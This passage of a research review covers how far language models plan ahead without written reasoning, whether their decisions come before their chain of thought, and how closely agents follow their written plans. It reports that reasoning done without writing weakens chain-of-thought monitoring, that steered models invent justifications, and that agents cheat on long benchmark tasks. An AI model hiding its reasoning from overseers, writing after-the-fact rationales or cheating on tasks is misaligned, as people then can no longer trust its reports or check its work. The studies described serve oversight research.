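Xu and colleagues measure depth by $m$, the number of links between source and target (3 here). They leave out graphs with $m = 2$ because the answer is then the node next to the target.

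A model that guesses among $k$ branches is right $1/k$ of the time, so the researchers convert accuracy into a skill score:

$$\text{Skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

Guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.4 with two branches, but 0.67 with ten.

The test used 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches at each depth. A model passes a depth if, for at least one of these branch counts, it scores so high that guessing would do as well at most once in 100,000 tests. This is a low bar, since 26 correct answers on 100 problems are enough with ten branches.

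### How many steps models discovered

Xu and colleagues trained each model on problems of a single depth and gave it only the correct first node as feedback, so it got no credit for tracing part of the route.

| Model | Greatest depth learned |
|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 5 |

The small transformer had only 1.6 million parameters. The smallest Qwen model had thousands of times more, but learned no greater depth. Size helped more with the number of branches than with depth. On problems with ten branches and only three steps, the small transformer failed, while Qwen2.5-7B solved them perfectly.

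Training usually had two stages. A model first learned to name any neighbour of the source, which gives only chance accuracy. Its accuracy then either jumped to nearly perfect or stayed at chance. When the small transformer stayed at chance, it memorised its training graphs. Adding layers, attention heads or width didn't help the small transformer succeed at four steps.

The limit is less clear-cut than it appears in the table. At five steps, Qwen3-32B succeeded with four and five branches but failed with two, three and ten, while GPT-4o failed only with four. Since adding branches didn't consistently lead to failure, whether a model learns the method may depend partly on luck in training. GPT-4o also had only 100 training examples for each kind of graph, so it might have managed more steps with more data.

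Outside researchers couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues tested it by prompting, with its reasoning switched off. It passed tests of up to five steps without examples and up to seven with three solved problems in the prompt, but failed at eight. At six steps, the examples raised its average skill from 0.19 to 0.63. GPT-5.4 may have met similar problems in its original training, so this result doesn't show what it could discover from final answers alone.

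### Discovering a method and running it

Models could apply the method to routes that were too long to learn it from. Some models trained only on five-step problems did better than chance on problems of up to eight steps, but models trained on six-step problems never did better than chance.

The models' mistakes also suggest that they had learned to trace back from the target. Beyond its training depth, 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers were on the correct branch but too far from the source, such as 8 instead of 1 in the drawing. In the small transformer, early layers attended to the target and later layers to nodes nearer the source. Xu and colleagues didn't change these attention patterns to see whether the answers depended on them.

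When the researchers trained models to write out the route backwards ("5 8 1" in the drawing), the task became easy. The Qwen models learned to solve even twenty-step problems in about 20 training updates. But this changed two things at once. The models could now write down their intermediate steps, and the training showed them what those steps should be.

A further experiment helps separate these two effects. The researchers taught the small transformer to write the whole route, then removed the written nodes one at a time until only the answer remained. With two branches, it could then solve six-step problems without writing anything, twice the depth it had reached without this training. With three, four or five branches it still solved only three-step problems, and with ten it failed even at those. So the network was able to learn a longer search than it had found by itself, at least on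 narrow graphs.

This distinction explains most of an apparent conflict between earlier studies. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024), Bachmann and Nagarajan reported that transformers failed completely on star graphs. The models had to write the whole path from the source, and during training they saw the correct path up to each node they predicted. A model that has seen node 1 can find node 8 by following a link, so it can get every node after the first right without planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan called this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its audience.

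Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, found the same failure on two-branch graphs, where accuracy stayed at 50% however much training data they used. Each path had five nodes including the source, so it took four steps to follow. Xu and colleagues' small transformer also failed at four steps, and its success at three steps is a new result.

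Saparov and colleagues, in *Transformers struggle to learn to search* (2025), got small models to search much deeper. According to Xu and colleagues, these models handled at least 15 steps almost perfectly in a single forward pass. The models' training mixed easy and hard problems. Each extra step repeats the same operation, so a model that can trace two links can build on that to trace three.

Training at a single depth is also an unusually harsh test, because ordinary training data mixes easy and hard problems. A language model could have learned a longer search from that mix than it would from problems of one depth. However, GPT-5.4's training data presumably included path-finding problems of many lengths, and the model still failed at eight steps.

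### Predicting several tokens at once

Another way to make the method easier to discover is to change what the model predicts during training. In multi-token prediction, the network has $n$ outputs at each position, one for each of the next $n$ tokens. Training minimises

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p_j(x_{t+j}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

where $T$ is the length of the text and $p_j$ is the probability that output $j$ gives to the token $j$ places ahead. With $n = 1$, this is ordinary next-token prediction. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the trained model still wrote one token at a time, using only its first output.

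Training models to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100%, with half a million training examples, on the two-branch graphs where ordinary training stayed at 50%. Huang and colleagues tested whether multi-token prediction helped only by preventing the Clever Hans cheat. They used trees that branch at every node along the route, so that a model could no longer follow a single link to the next answer. Ordinary training improved with more data on these trees, but multi-token prediction still did better in most conditions.

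Predicting several tokens at once also helped on 3-SAT, a logic problem that requires choosing true or false for each of several variables so that a list of conditions holds. Accuracy rose from 10.4% with ordinary training to 87.5% when the model predicted seven tokens at once. In Countdown, which requires combining given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

Huang and colleagues explain the benefit with a two-layer network and a very small graph. Suppose the links are 3→7, 7→2, 3→6 and 6→0, and the model has to get from 3 to 0. The hard part is choosing 6. A two-layer network can do this in reverse:

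1. The first layer looks up the end node, 0.
2. The second layer finds the link that leads into 0, which starts at 6.

Under ordinary training, neither layer helps much until the other has learned its step, so training has little to reinforce. Multi-token prediction also trains the network to predict, before it writes 6, the 0 that comes after it. This directly rewards the first layer for looking up the end node. The second layer then only has to learn to match a link.

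The proof covers only this smallest case, with two links, which Xu and colleagues exclude from their measure because it needs no real lookahead. It explains how a network learns the first backward step but not how it learns to chain many of them. However, Huang and colleagues found similar attention patterns in a standard eight-layer network on larger star graphs. DeepSeek-V3 was also trained with a version of the method.

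In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) propose training the model to predict its own activations instead of several tokens. During training, a small extra network receives the main network's final activations $h_t$ and the next token, and predicts the next activations, $h_{t+1}$. They prove that if this prediction and ordinary next-token prediction both become perfect, $h_t$ must contain everything in the earlier text that helps predict the rest. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because a transformer can always look back at the earlier text. They report better lookahead planning than with next-token prediction alone.

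### How far a network could search

A transformer's layers run in sequence, so one might expect a network with $L$ layers to search about $L$ steps ahead. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove that it can do far better. For any $L$ of at least 3, they construct a network that can look ahead

$$1 + 2^{L-3}$$

steps. This gives 3 steps with four layers, 9 with six and 33 with eight.

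The distance grows so quickly because each added layer can double it. Suppose the activations for each node already record which nodes lie within four steps. The next layer can combine the records of those nodes into a record of every node within eight steps.

Ma and Sojoudi also show why one layer is not enough for depth-first search, which follows a branch until it reaches a dead end, then goes back and tries another. On densely connected graphs with $N$ nodes, a one-layer network needs attention capacity that grows at least as fast as $N^2$. With two layers, capacity that grows only as $N \log N$ can be enough.

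Xu and colleagues' small transformer had eight layers and learned only three steps of planning, and a 32-layer version did no better. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a two-layer network can learn depth-first search through training, but only from carefully chosen examples with the search written out. Its success therefore resembles that of the models Xu and colleagues taught to write the route backwards.

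### What newer models solve without writing

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can do much more without written reasoning than earlier models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this includes tasks that require an immediate numerical answer, where the model cannot write its reasoning in the answer or in tool calls instead.

The UK's AI Security Institute measured the improvement as a time horizon, which is how long people take to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. On competition mathematics without written reasoning, the horizon was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The institute warned that Astra's figure might be too high if the model's training data included some of the problems.

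*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) covers 37 sets of tasks, including puzzles, science and programming. In one set, the model has to follow chains of up to ten lookups, and Astra answered all 1,000 questions correctly. Following a chain resembles tracing a branch because each result is needed to find the next, but it need not involve choosing between routes.

The overall time horizon is much less certain. The researchers put it at roughly 15 to 40 minutes, but their short-answer tasks alone gave an estimate of 2.5 hours, because Astra scored almost perfectly on many of them. It fell to about 19 minutes only when they added ten imaginary sets of very long tasks and assumed that Astra would fail them all.

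Astra's horizons were far shorter on puzzles that clearly require planning. It reached 50% success on chess puzzles that take people about a minute and on Tower of London problems (rearranging balls on pegs) that take them about 20 seconds. An average over many kinds of task can therefore greatly overstate how far ahead a model plans.

The same researchers found that adding the numbers 1 to 500 to the prompt raised Astra's accuracy in competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%. The numbers contain no reasoning, but they presumably give the network more positions at which to compute. The amount of computation a model can do before it answers can therefore vary even when a test bans written reasoning.

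In an informal test, Subramani wrote questions that required several facts in sequence. Astra is unlikely to have seen them in training because they were new. One group asked for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A certain city's airport is named after the inventor, and each row of the table adds a step to finding that city.

| How the question identifies the city | Astra correct | GPT-5.6 Sol correct |
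|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The last national capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The last national capital down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "Albert Einstein's birth city" for Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five such steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. People who knew the facts could probably answer in under two minutes, so a 30-minute horizon in mathematics doesn't apply to every chain of reasoning.

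The cause of the improvement is unclear. Subramani suspects that Astra runs some of its layers repeatedly before each token, as the Sokoban network does, which would give it several chances to retrieve a fact and use the result. Raschka treats this design as a rumour. If the rumour is true, one forward pass in Astra may involve more sequential steps than one in an ordinary transformer with the same number of layers.

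Xu and colleagues thought the limit was unlikely to disappear suddenly in the most capable models. Astra's results suggest that models can now carry out considerably more steps without writing them down, which OpenAI considers a problem for monitoring. None of these tests used star graphs, so they can't show how far Astra would get beyond GPT-5.4's seven steps. They also don't test whether Astra can discover the necessary methods itself, because it may have learned them from easier problems or from written solutions.

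## Whether the decision comes before the written reasoning

Most current models write some reasoning before they act, though they can also work out a good deal without writing it down. The written reasoning may produce the choice or explain one the model has already made. Suppose a coding agent writes that it will run the tests because its last edit might have broken something. That prediction led to the action only if the agent had not already decided to run the tests.

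Researchers use probes and interventions at different points in the reasoning to find when the model makes its decision. They also use forced answering, in which they stop the reasoning partway and make the model answer at once.

### Tool decisions before the first word of reasoning

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied the simple decision of whether to call a tool. Each prompt contained a request and a list of tools. Depending on the request, the model should call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or explain that no tool would help. The main experiments used two small open reasoning models (Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B) and two benchmarks (When2Call and BFCL).

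The researchers scored their probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random case with a tool call above a random case without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Probes scored above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks just before the first token of reasoning. The score dipped early, about 5% of the way through the reasoning, and was close to 1 by the end.

Some of this early signal may reflect the prompt, since some When2Call prompts offer no tools. The researchers therefore also steered the models, much as Maar and colleagues did with rhymes. They took the average difference in activations between "call" and "no call" decisions, then added it to induce tool calls or subtracted it to prevent them. Esakkiraja and colleagues report that this flipped 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. The table shows the rates at the strongest setting,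 each based on 100 test cases.

| Model and benchmark | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so the flips were not just the result of disturbing the network.

In one case the user wrote "play baby Shark", and the only available tool was a volume control. The probe put the probability of a tool call at 0.16. Without steering, Qwen3-4B wrote in its reasoning that it had no way to play music, and it replied to the user accordingly. With steering, it again wrote that the tool only adjusted the volume. It then concluded, with no support in its reasoning, "So the correct action is to set the volume to 100", and called the tool to do so.

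Such weak justifications were common. Two other language models compared the steered and unsteered responses, and for Qwen3-4B on When2Call, their judgments agreed on 58 of the induced calls. In 53 of these, the reasoning contained invented facts, settings or user wishes. In the other five, it mentioned an obstacle and then dismissed it.

Steering away from a tool call often made the reasoning longer. When a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen3-4B normally called a search tool after five sentences of reasoning. With steering, it wrote nearly three times as much, treated the lack of a state name as a problem, and responded with a request for more details.

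These results show that a model's written reasoning can adapt to a choice imposed by steering. But the researchers kept adding the steering direction while the model wrote its reasoning and chose its action, so the altered reasoning may have helped cause the tool call. The results therefore don't show that the model had finished deciding before it wrote anything.

### Early leanings can change

The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, either the model's decision changed or one of the predictions was wrong.

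In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested directly whether an early answer can be overturned. They gave yes-or-no questions to five chat models without special training in reasoning. One task was to spot anachronisms, such as a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into an iPhone. On this task, probes could predict the models' answers almost perfectly before the models wrote any reasoning.

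Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 14% of the anachronism answers, but replacing it with similar reasoning that contained a mistake changed 52% to 78%, depending on the model. The models had an answer in advance and didn't need the text to reach it, but they often changed it when the text supported a different one.

An early signal may not match the answer the model would give at that moment. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tracked the model's preferred answer as it worked through arithmetic in writing. This answer changed substantially and usually became reliably correct only near the end.

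### Easy and hard questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared what a model's activations reveal about its answer with what its text reveals. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, on two multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Redux mostly requires recalling facts, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that take several steps.

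At each point in the reasoning, the researchers predicted the final answer with a probe and with forced answering. They also had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and report whether the reasoning had reached an answer. On the recall questions, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, well before Gemini could identify an answer. On the hard questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually.

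The researchers measured the gap between how quickly the probe and the reader became more accurate as the reasoning went on. A gap near zero means that the answer became readable in the text about as fast as in the activations. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged somewhat even on GPQA-Diamond's hard questions.

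Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative if the model keeps deliberating in writing after it is internally confident. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe had given the model's final answer a probability above 90% from the beginning. On a question about printing part of a list in Python 3, by contrast, the probe first predicted an answer that would be right in Python 2, and its prediction changed when the model wrote about the difference between the versions.

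Changes of mind in the text seem to reflect real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 responses to the recall questions, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realisation in 2.0% of the steps in these responses, compared with 4.5% in the others.

It is less clear whether the text or the activations change first. On the recall questions, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to reconsider in writing shortly after the probe's prediction had shifted. In GPT-OSS the text tended to change first, and the results depended on how many steps the researchers counted as "shortly after". The Python example is therefore not evidence of a general rule about timing.

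Difficulty also depends on the model. On the same recall questions, probes could read the answer earlier in larger versions of DeepSeek-R1, while their accuracy on the smallest version started near chance. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) found a similar effect of difficulty within one small chat model, Gemma-3-4B. Before the model wrote any reasoning, the correct answer was the most prominent word somewhere in its activations for 89% to 92% of simple recall questions, but for only 39% to 63% of questions that required several steps. In ordering puzzles, the answer appeared only during the last steps of the reasoning.

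Forcing a model to answer partway through its reasoning gives similar results without a probe. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, made Qwen3-4B answer after every sentence of its reasoning. Its answer changed at some point in only 32% of cases, and almost never when the task was to choose a tool, which supports the finding that simple tool decisions often come early. After its last change of answer, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average.

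A model can also reach a decision partway through its written reasoning and then continue writing without changing it. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) excluded problems that a model could answer correctly without reasoning. On the rest, the model's confidence in its final answer usually rose abruptly, often within a single sentence. Gemma 4 26B typically reached this point after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43% to 68%. The timing depended more on the model than on the task.

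To check whether the text before the point of commitment affected the answer, the researchers altered a fifth of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on competition mathematics. The model kept its original answer in 61% of runs when they altered numbers up to that point and had it answer there, and in 95% when they altered only later numbers.

### Whether probes detect the next option mentioned

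When a model compares several options in writing, it has to name them, and just before it names one, its activations must contain the information needed to write that name. A probe that seems to detect the final answer may therefore be detecting the next option the model will mention. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested this possibility on artificial logic puzzles.

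The researchers took activations from the token just before a model first mentioned a wrong option, when it had not yet named the right one. They trained one probe to predict the option about to be mentioned and another to predict the final answer. Chance accuracy is slightly higher for the first probe because the next option mentioned is never the right one.

| Model | Next option mentioned (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
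|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

Both models wrote this reasoning in an ordinary answer, without a separate thinking mode. Han and colleagues also tested a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Their probes predicted its next option 79.4% of the time and its final answer 30.3% of the time. A control probe trained on shuffled labels should have scored at most about 33% on the next option, but it scored 42.6% because models tend to discuss the options in order. The researchers therefore don't count this result as support for their objection.

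Their next experiment gave the opposite result. In Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode on, probes predicted the final answer 62.8 percentage points better than a simple baseline, and the next option only 23.0 points better. The probes could predict the final answer before the model had mentioned any option. When the model answered wrongly, they usually predicted its wrong answer instead of the correct one, so they were tracking the model's choice. The model, the questions and the type of probe all differed from the first experiment, and the researchers could not determine which of these reversed the result.

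The objection is therefore a serious problem for a probe placed in the middle of reasoning that names several options, but less of a problem for Esakkiraja and colleagues' earliest probe, since the model still had all its reasoning to write before it could call a tool. Their nearly perfect scores at the end of the reasoning are less informative, because the model was about to write its action. Forced answering avoids the problem because it records an actual answer.

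### Training and thinking mode

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found both orders, decision first and reasoning first, in versions of Qwen3-8B. The model followed a group conversation and had to decide whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking was the right choice at about 13% of the points tested.

When the original model ran with thinking mode on, probes could barely read its decision before it began to reason. Their AUROC was 0.664, compared with 0.631 for a predictor that used only the words of the conversation. The probes' AUROC stayed near that level through three quarters of the reasoning and reached 0.976 at the end. Mendi and Bent also trained a version to give its decision immediately, with thinking mode off. Probes could read that version's decision from the prompt with an AUROC of 0.997.

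The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the researchers probed the second version when it was about to write its decision. The low scores in the middle of the original model's reasoning are also weak evidence that it was still undecided. Each probe used the activations at a single token, and Boppana and colleagues found that such probes did little better than chance even when probes using many tokens could recover the answer. The main test used short extracts, but in complete conversations there was also a modest early signal that the words alone didn't explain.

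With its thinking mode off, the original model spoke at 98.9% of the points where it should have stayed silent. To test whether the content of the reasoning mattered, Mendi and Bent cut the reasoning off halfway, which changed many decisions. Neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Part of the effect therefore came from disrupting the usual format, but the smaller change with real reasoning suggests that its content had a modest effect.

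Training a model to reason may also lead it to decide during the written reasoning instead of before it. When Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, the answer was harder to read in advance than in the chat models on three of the four tasks. Steering had almost no effect, even on the anachronism task, where the answer was still easy to read in advance, but the steering method may have suited this model poorly. Esakkiraja and colleagues could predict the same model's tool decisions before it reasoned, so a model trained to reason can still make simple choices early.

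Thinking mode also affected how easily Qwen3-4B could be steered. On When2Call, the strongest steering induced a tool call in 62% of cases with thinking on and 29% with it off. If the decision were already fixed before the model wrote its reasoning, thinking mode probably would not make steering so much more effective. Steering probably worked partly by changing the written reasoning, although it was also applied at more tokens because the responses were longer.

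A developer can also set the order by training a model to write its action either before or after its reasoning. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a driving model that reasoned before acting. When they replaced its reasoning with an incorrect version, its navigation score fell from 72.1% to 11.8%. Models trained to act first performed better, but their explanations were written after the action and so cannot have caused it.

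A model most often decides before writing its reasoning when it can answer from memory, only has to make a simple choice such as whether to use a tool, or has learned to respond immediately. It is more likely to reach its decision through the written reasoning when the problem takes several steps for that particular model and its thinking mode is on. Even then, it may settle on an answer well before it stops writing.

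## Comparing agents' written plans with what they do

A job such as repairing a program takes dozens of actions. A plan written at the start could guide the later ones, even if the model chooses its next action before it writes any reasoning. The software that runs an agent can log every action, so researchers can compare the plan with the log without looking inside the network.

### How researchers score adherence

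Researchers score adherence by extracting the steps of the plan that an agent could carry out and matching each one to the logged actions. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, give an example from ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. The plan was to go to the countertop, take the mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in it. The agent visited two countertops before it found the mug, then did the remaining steps in order. Under the researchers' rule, it followed the plan because every step has a matching action in the right order, and extra actions are allowed between them.

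When an agent learns something that makes its plan out of date and openly writes a new one, a fair test compares its actions with the new plan. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines adherence this way. An agent that changes course without writing a new plan loses points, even if the change was sensible.

Jia and colleagues' goal-plan-action framework scores how closely an agent follows its plan separately from the quality of the plan and from whether the agent reaches its goal. An agent can follow a bad plan exactly, or drop its plan and still succeed. A language model assigns each score on a scale from 0 to 3, judging only that aspect of the agent's log.

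The researchers compared these judges' scores with a person's on 59 logs from a web research system, counting the two middle scores as equal. The adherence judge matched the person's score 86.4% of the time. The average across six judges was 73.1%, and the efficiency judge had a match rate of 35.6%. The adherence judge also caught 89% of the adherence errors that human annotators had listed, but only 52% of the errors it flagged were on their list. Some of the others were real errors that the annotators had missed, so its true precision is probably higher than 52%.

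Adherence can be scored only when an agent records its plan. Jia and colleagues could not score it for two of the three systems they studied, because those systems' logs contained no explicit plan.

### Programming agents with complete, altered and missing plans

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs of programming agents that were trying to fix reported bugs in real software. They used four models and eight plan settings. The standard plan, which the developers of such agents often put in the prompt, has four phases:

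1. Navigation: find and read the relevant files.
2. Reproduction: write a test that fails because of the bug.
3. Patch: edit the program.
4. Validation: test the edited program.

Software sorted the logged actions into phases. A new test counted as reproduction if it came before the first edit and as validation if it came after an edit. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with the software's.

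If $\Phi$ is the set of phases in the plan and $A$ is the set of phases in the log, the compliance score is

$$PC = \left(\frac{|\Phi \cap A|}{|\Phi|} \times \frac{\ell}{|\Phi|} \times \frac{|\Phi|}{|\Phi \cup A|}\right)^{1/3}$$

The first fraction is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out. In the second, $\ell$ is the largest number of phases whose first appearances follow the planned order. The third falls when the agent does things outside the plan. An agent that reproduces the bug before navigating, but otherwise follows the plan, has fractions of 1, 3/4 and 1 and scores 0.91. One that only navigates and patches scores 0.63. One that follows the whole plan but also runs the project's existing tests scores 0.93, although running those tests is good practice.

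In one setting, the agents received the standard plan again every five steps. The table shows their average compliance.

| Model | Bugs it fixed | Bugs it didn't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Reminding the agents of the plan, rather than giving it only once, improved compliance for DeepSeek-V3 and left it about the same for the other three models, but all four fixed more bugs. The reminders may therefore have helped partly by bringing the agents back to the task, not only by making them follow the plan more closely.

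Low compliance isn't always a fault. GPT-5 mini, for example, often skipped reproducing a bug when it was easy and the report already contained enough information to find it, but followed the plan more closely when a bug was hard.

### What changing the plan adds

A high compliance score doesn't show that the plan caused the actions, because the agent might have done the same things without it. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, Devstral-small still mostly navigated, reproduced, patched and validated, in that order. GPT-5 mini often followed the same order but skipped reproduction, while the two DeepSeek models tended to go straight from navigation to patching. The models had evidently learned their own routines in training.

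If changing a plan changes an agent's actions, the plan's text must have some causal role. In the clearest example, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini received a plan that left out only the step of reproducing the bug. They reproduced bugs less consistently with this plan than with no plan, so its text weakened a routine they would otherwise have followed.

Some routines were harder to change. When the plan put patching before reproduction, Devstral-small often still reproduced the bug first. On the bugs it fixed, its score for following the plan's order was 0.75, compared with 0.99 when it received reminders of the standard plan. DeepSeek-V3 often followed the new order, and doing so had almost no effect on its success.

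All four models fixed fewer bugs without a plan, although the difference was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini. Liu and colleagues also conclude that a poor plan is worse than none. They made each poor plan by removing either reproduction or validation from the standard plan. GPT-5 mini did much worse when its plan omitted validation, apparently because it submitted faulty patches that it would otherwise have caught.

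DeepSeek-R1's results support this conclusion less strongly. When the plan left out reproduction, the model wrote malformed tool requests in 349 cases, which often ended the run. It did the same in 413 cases when the researchers added a final step asking for a summary of the changes. Since writing a summary should not make a bug harder to fix, much of this model's trouble probably came from its sensitivity to the prompt.

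A standard plan can also do harm, since each model fixed some bugs only without one. In the cases the researchers inspected, the plan had led the agent to write an incorrect reproduction test and then keep changing its patch to pass that test. But an agent that produces the right patch without reproducing the bug may have seen the solution in training. Compliance with the plan was 13% lower on average on a second set of bugs, chosen to overlap less with training data. These bugs were also harder, and agents often kept navigating and patching without reaching validation.

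These experiments show that written plans can influence actions, but an agent can follow a plan without predicting the outcome of any step. The agents also didn't write these plans themselves.

### Plans that agents write themselves

Oota and colleagues had three models choose a type of plan, write the plan and then carry it out. The plan stayed in the prompt, but nothing forced the agent to follow it. The table shows how often the agent carried out, in order, every step the researchers could check.

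| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 27% | 24% | 22% |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 45% | 36% | 28% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 25% | 24% | 12% |
| WebArena (websites) | 68% | 42% | 61% |

The paper's summary gives a range of 22% to 45% for the first three sets of tasks, which leaves out Gemma's 12%.

Agents followed longer plans less often, as expected when missing a single step counts as failure. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 followed 37% of plans with four or five steps and 21% of those with six or seven, which is roughly the drop expected if it were equally likely to carry out each step. Gemma's rate fell from 50% to 5%, a drop much too steep to explain this way. But agents had at most 24 actions per task, so some may have run out of actions instead of abandoning their plans.

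The results also depended on the type of plan. These are the rates for Mind2Web, which had the most tasks:

| Type of plan | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential: revise the remaining steps along the way | 57% | 51% | 70% |
| Predefined: fix all the steps in advance | 29% | 26% | 15% |
| Hierarchical: divide the task into subgoals | 15% | 17% | 23% |
| Search: list alternative routes | 0% | 7% | 1% |

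Hierarchical plans were also longer than every other type except search plans, so their structure may not be the main problem. Predefined plans did slightly better than sequential ones on software bugs. The figures for search plans mean little, because the models rarely chose them and because an agent shouldn't carry out every alternative. For example, an agent that plans to look for a tomato in the fridge or else on the countertop has no reason to check the countertop if it finds one in the fridge.

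All these rates depend on judgments that people find difficult. Two people who checked 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed on only 71% of them. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.35. The automatic checker agreed with each of them about as well, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.34.

Writing a plan made little difference to success. DeepSeek-V4 completed 44% of ALFWorld tasks without a plan and 48% with one, but the share of software bugs it fixed fell from 38% to 36%. Success rose much more when software controlled how the agent carried out each type of plan. DeepSeek-V4 then completed 56% of ALFWorld tasks with predefined plans, 84% with hierarchical ones and 92% with search, where the agent tried several plans and a language model picked the most promising result.

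Besides enforcing a plan, this control software could divide the work, prompt the model to replan or allow several attempts. Extra attempts don't fully explain the results, because DeepSeek-V4 succeeded on only 53% of ALFWorld tasks when it made three attempts without a plan and a language model picked one.

A language model's rating of a plan was a poor guide to whether the plan would work. On ALFWorld, the correlation between the rating and the agent's success was never above 0.18. The models also did not reliably match the type of plan to the task. Their choices did about as well as assigning the same mix of types to tasks at random.

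### Why success on long tasks is only indirect evidence

Agents can now complete software jobs that would take a person many hours, which might seem to require planning. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gives a current measure of this ability. It uses over a hundred software tasks to estimate agents' time horizons, again at a 50% success rate.

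An agent's time horizon can grow without any improvement in its planning. Suppose a job takes 50 steps and an agent gets each one right 98% of the time. If any mistake ruins the job, the agent finishes it 36% of the time. If it learns to notice and repair half its mistakes, it finishes 61% of the time, although it looks no further ahead than before. Making fewer mistakes at each step would have the same effect. An agent might also succeed by remembering a solution from training, or by following a learned routine such as the one Devstral-small used without a plan.

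Long tasks also give agents more opportunities to cheat. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's June 2026 estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures reliable. The longest horizons are uncertain even without cheating, because only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. In a January update to its tasks, METR (2026) noted that few of them were still too hard for the newest models.

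### How well people check a displayed plan

Many programming agents now show the user a plan before they start work. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, tested this feature with 24 people who used an agent to build spreadsheets. The agent asked questions, then wrote a plan of up to seven steps that the user could edit. People preferred this agent to one that started immediately, and they asked for fewer changes afterwards. The finished spreadsheets, however, were similar.

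A tidy plan may also make mistakes harder to find. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, logic and factual problems in six formats. The researchers had inserted a single error into some of the solutions. The table compares three of the formats.

| Format | Found the step with the error | Saw an error in a correct solution | Chose it as their favourite |
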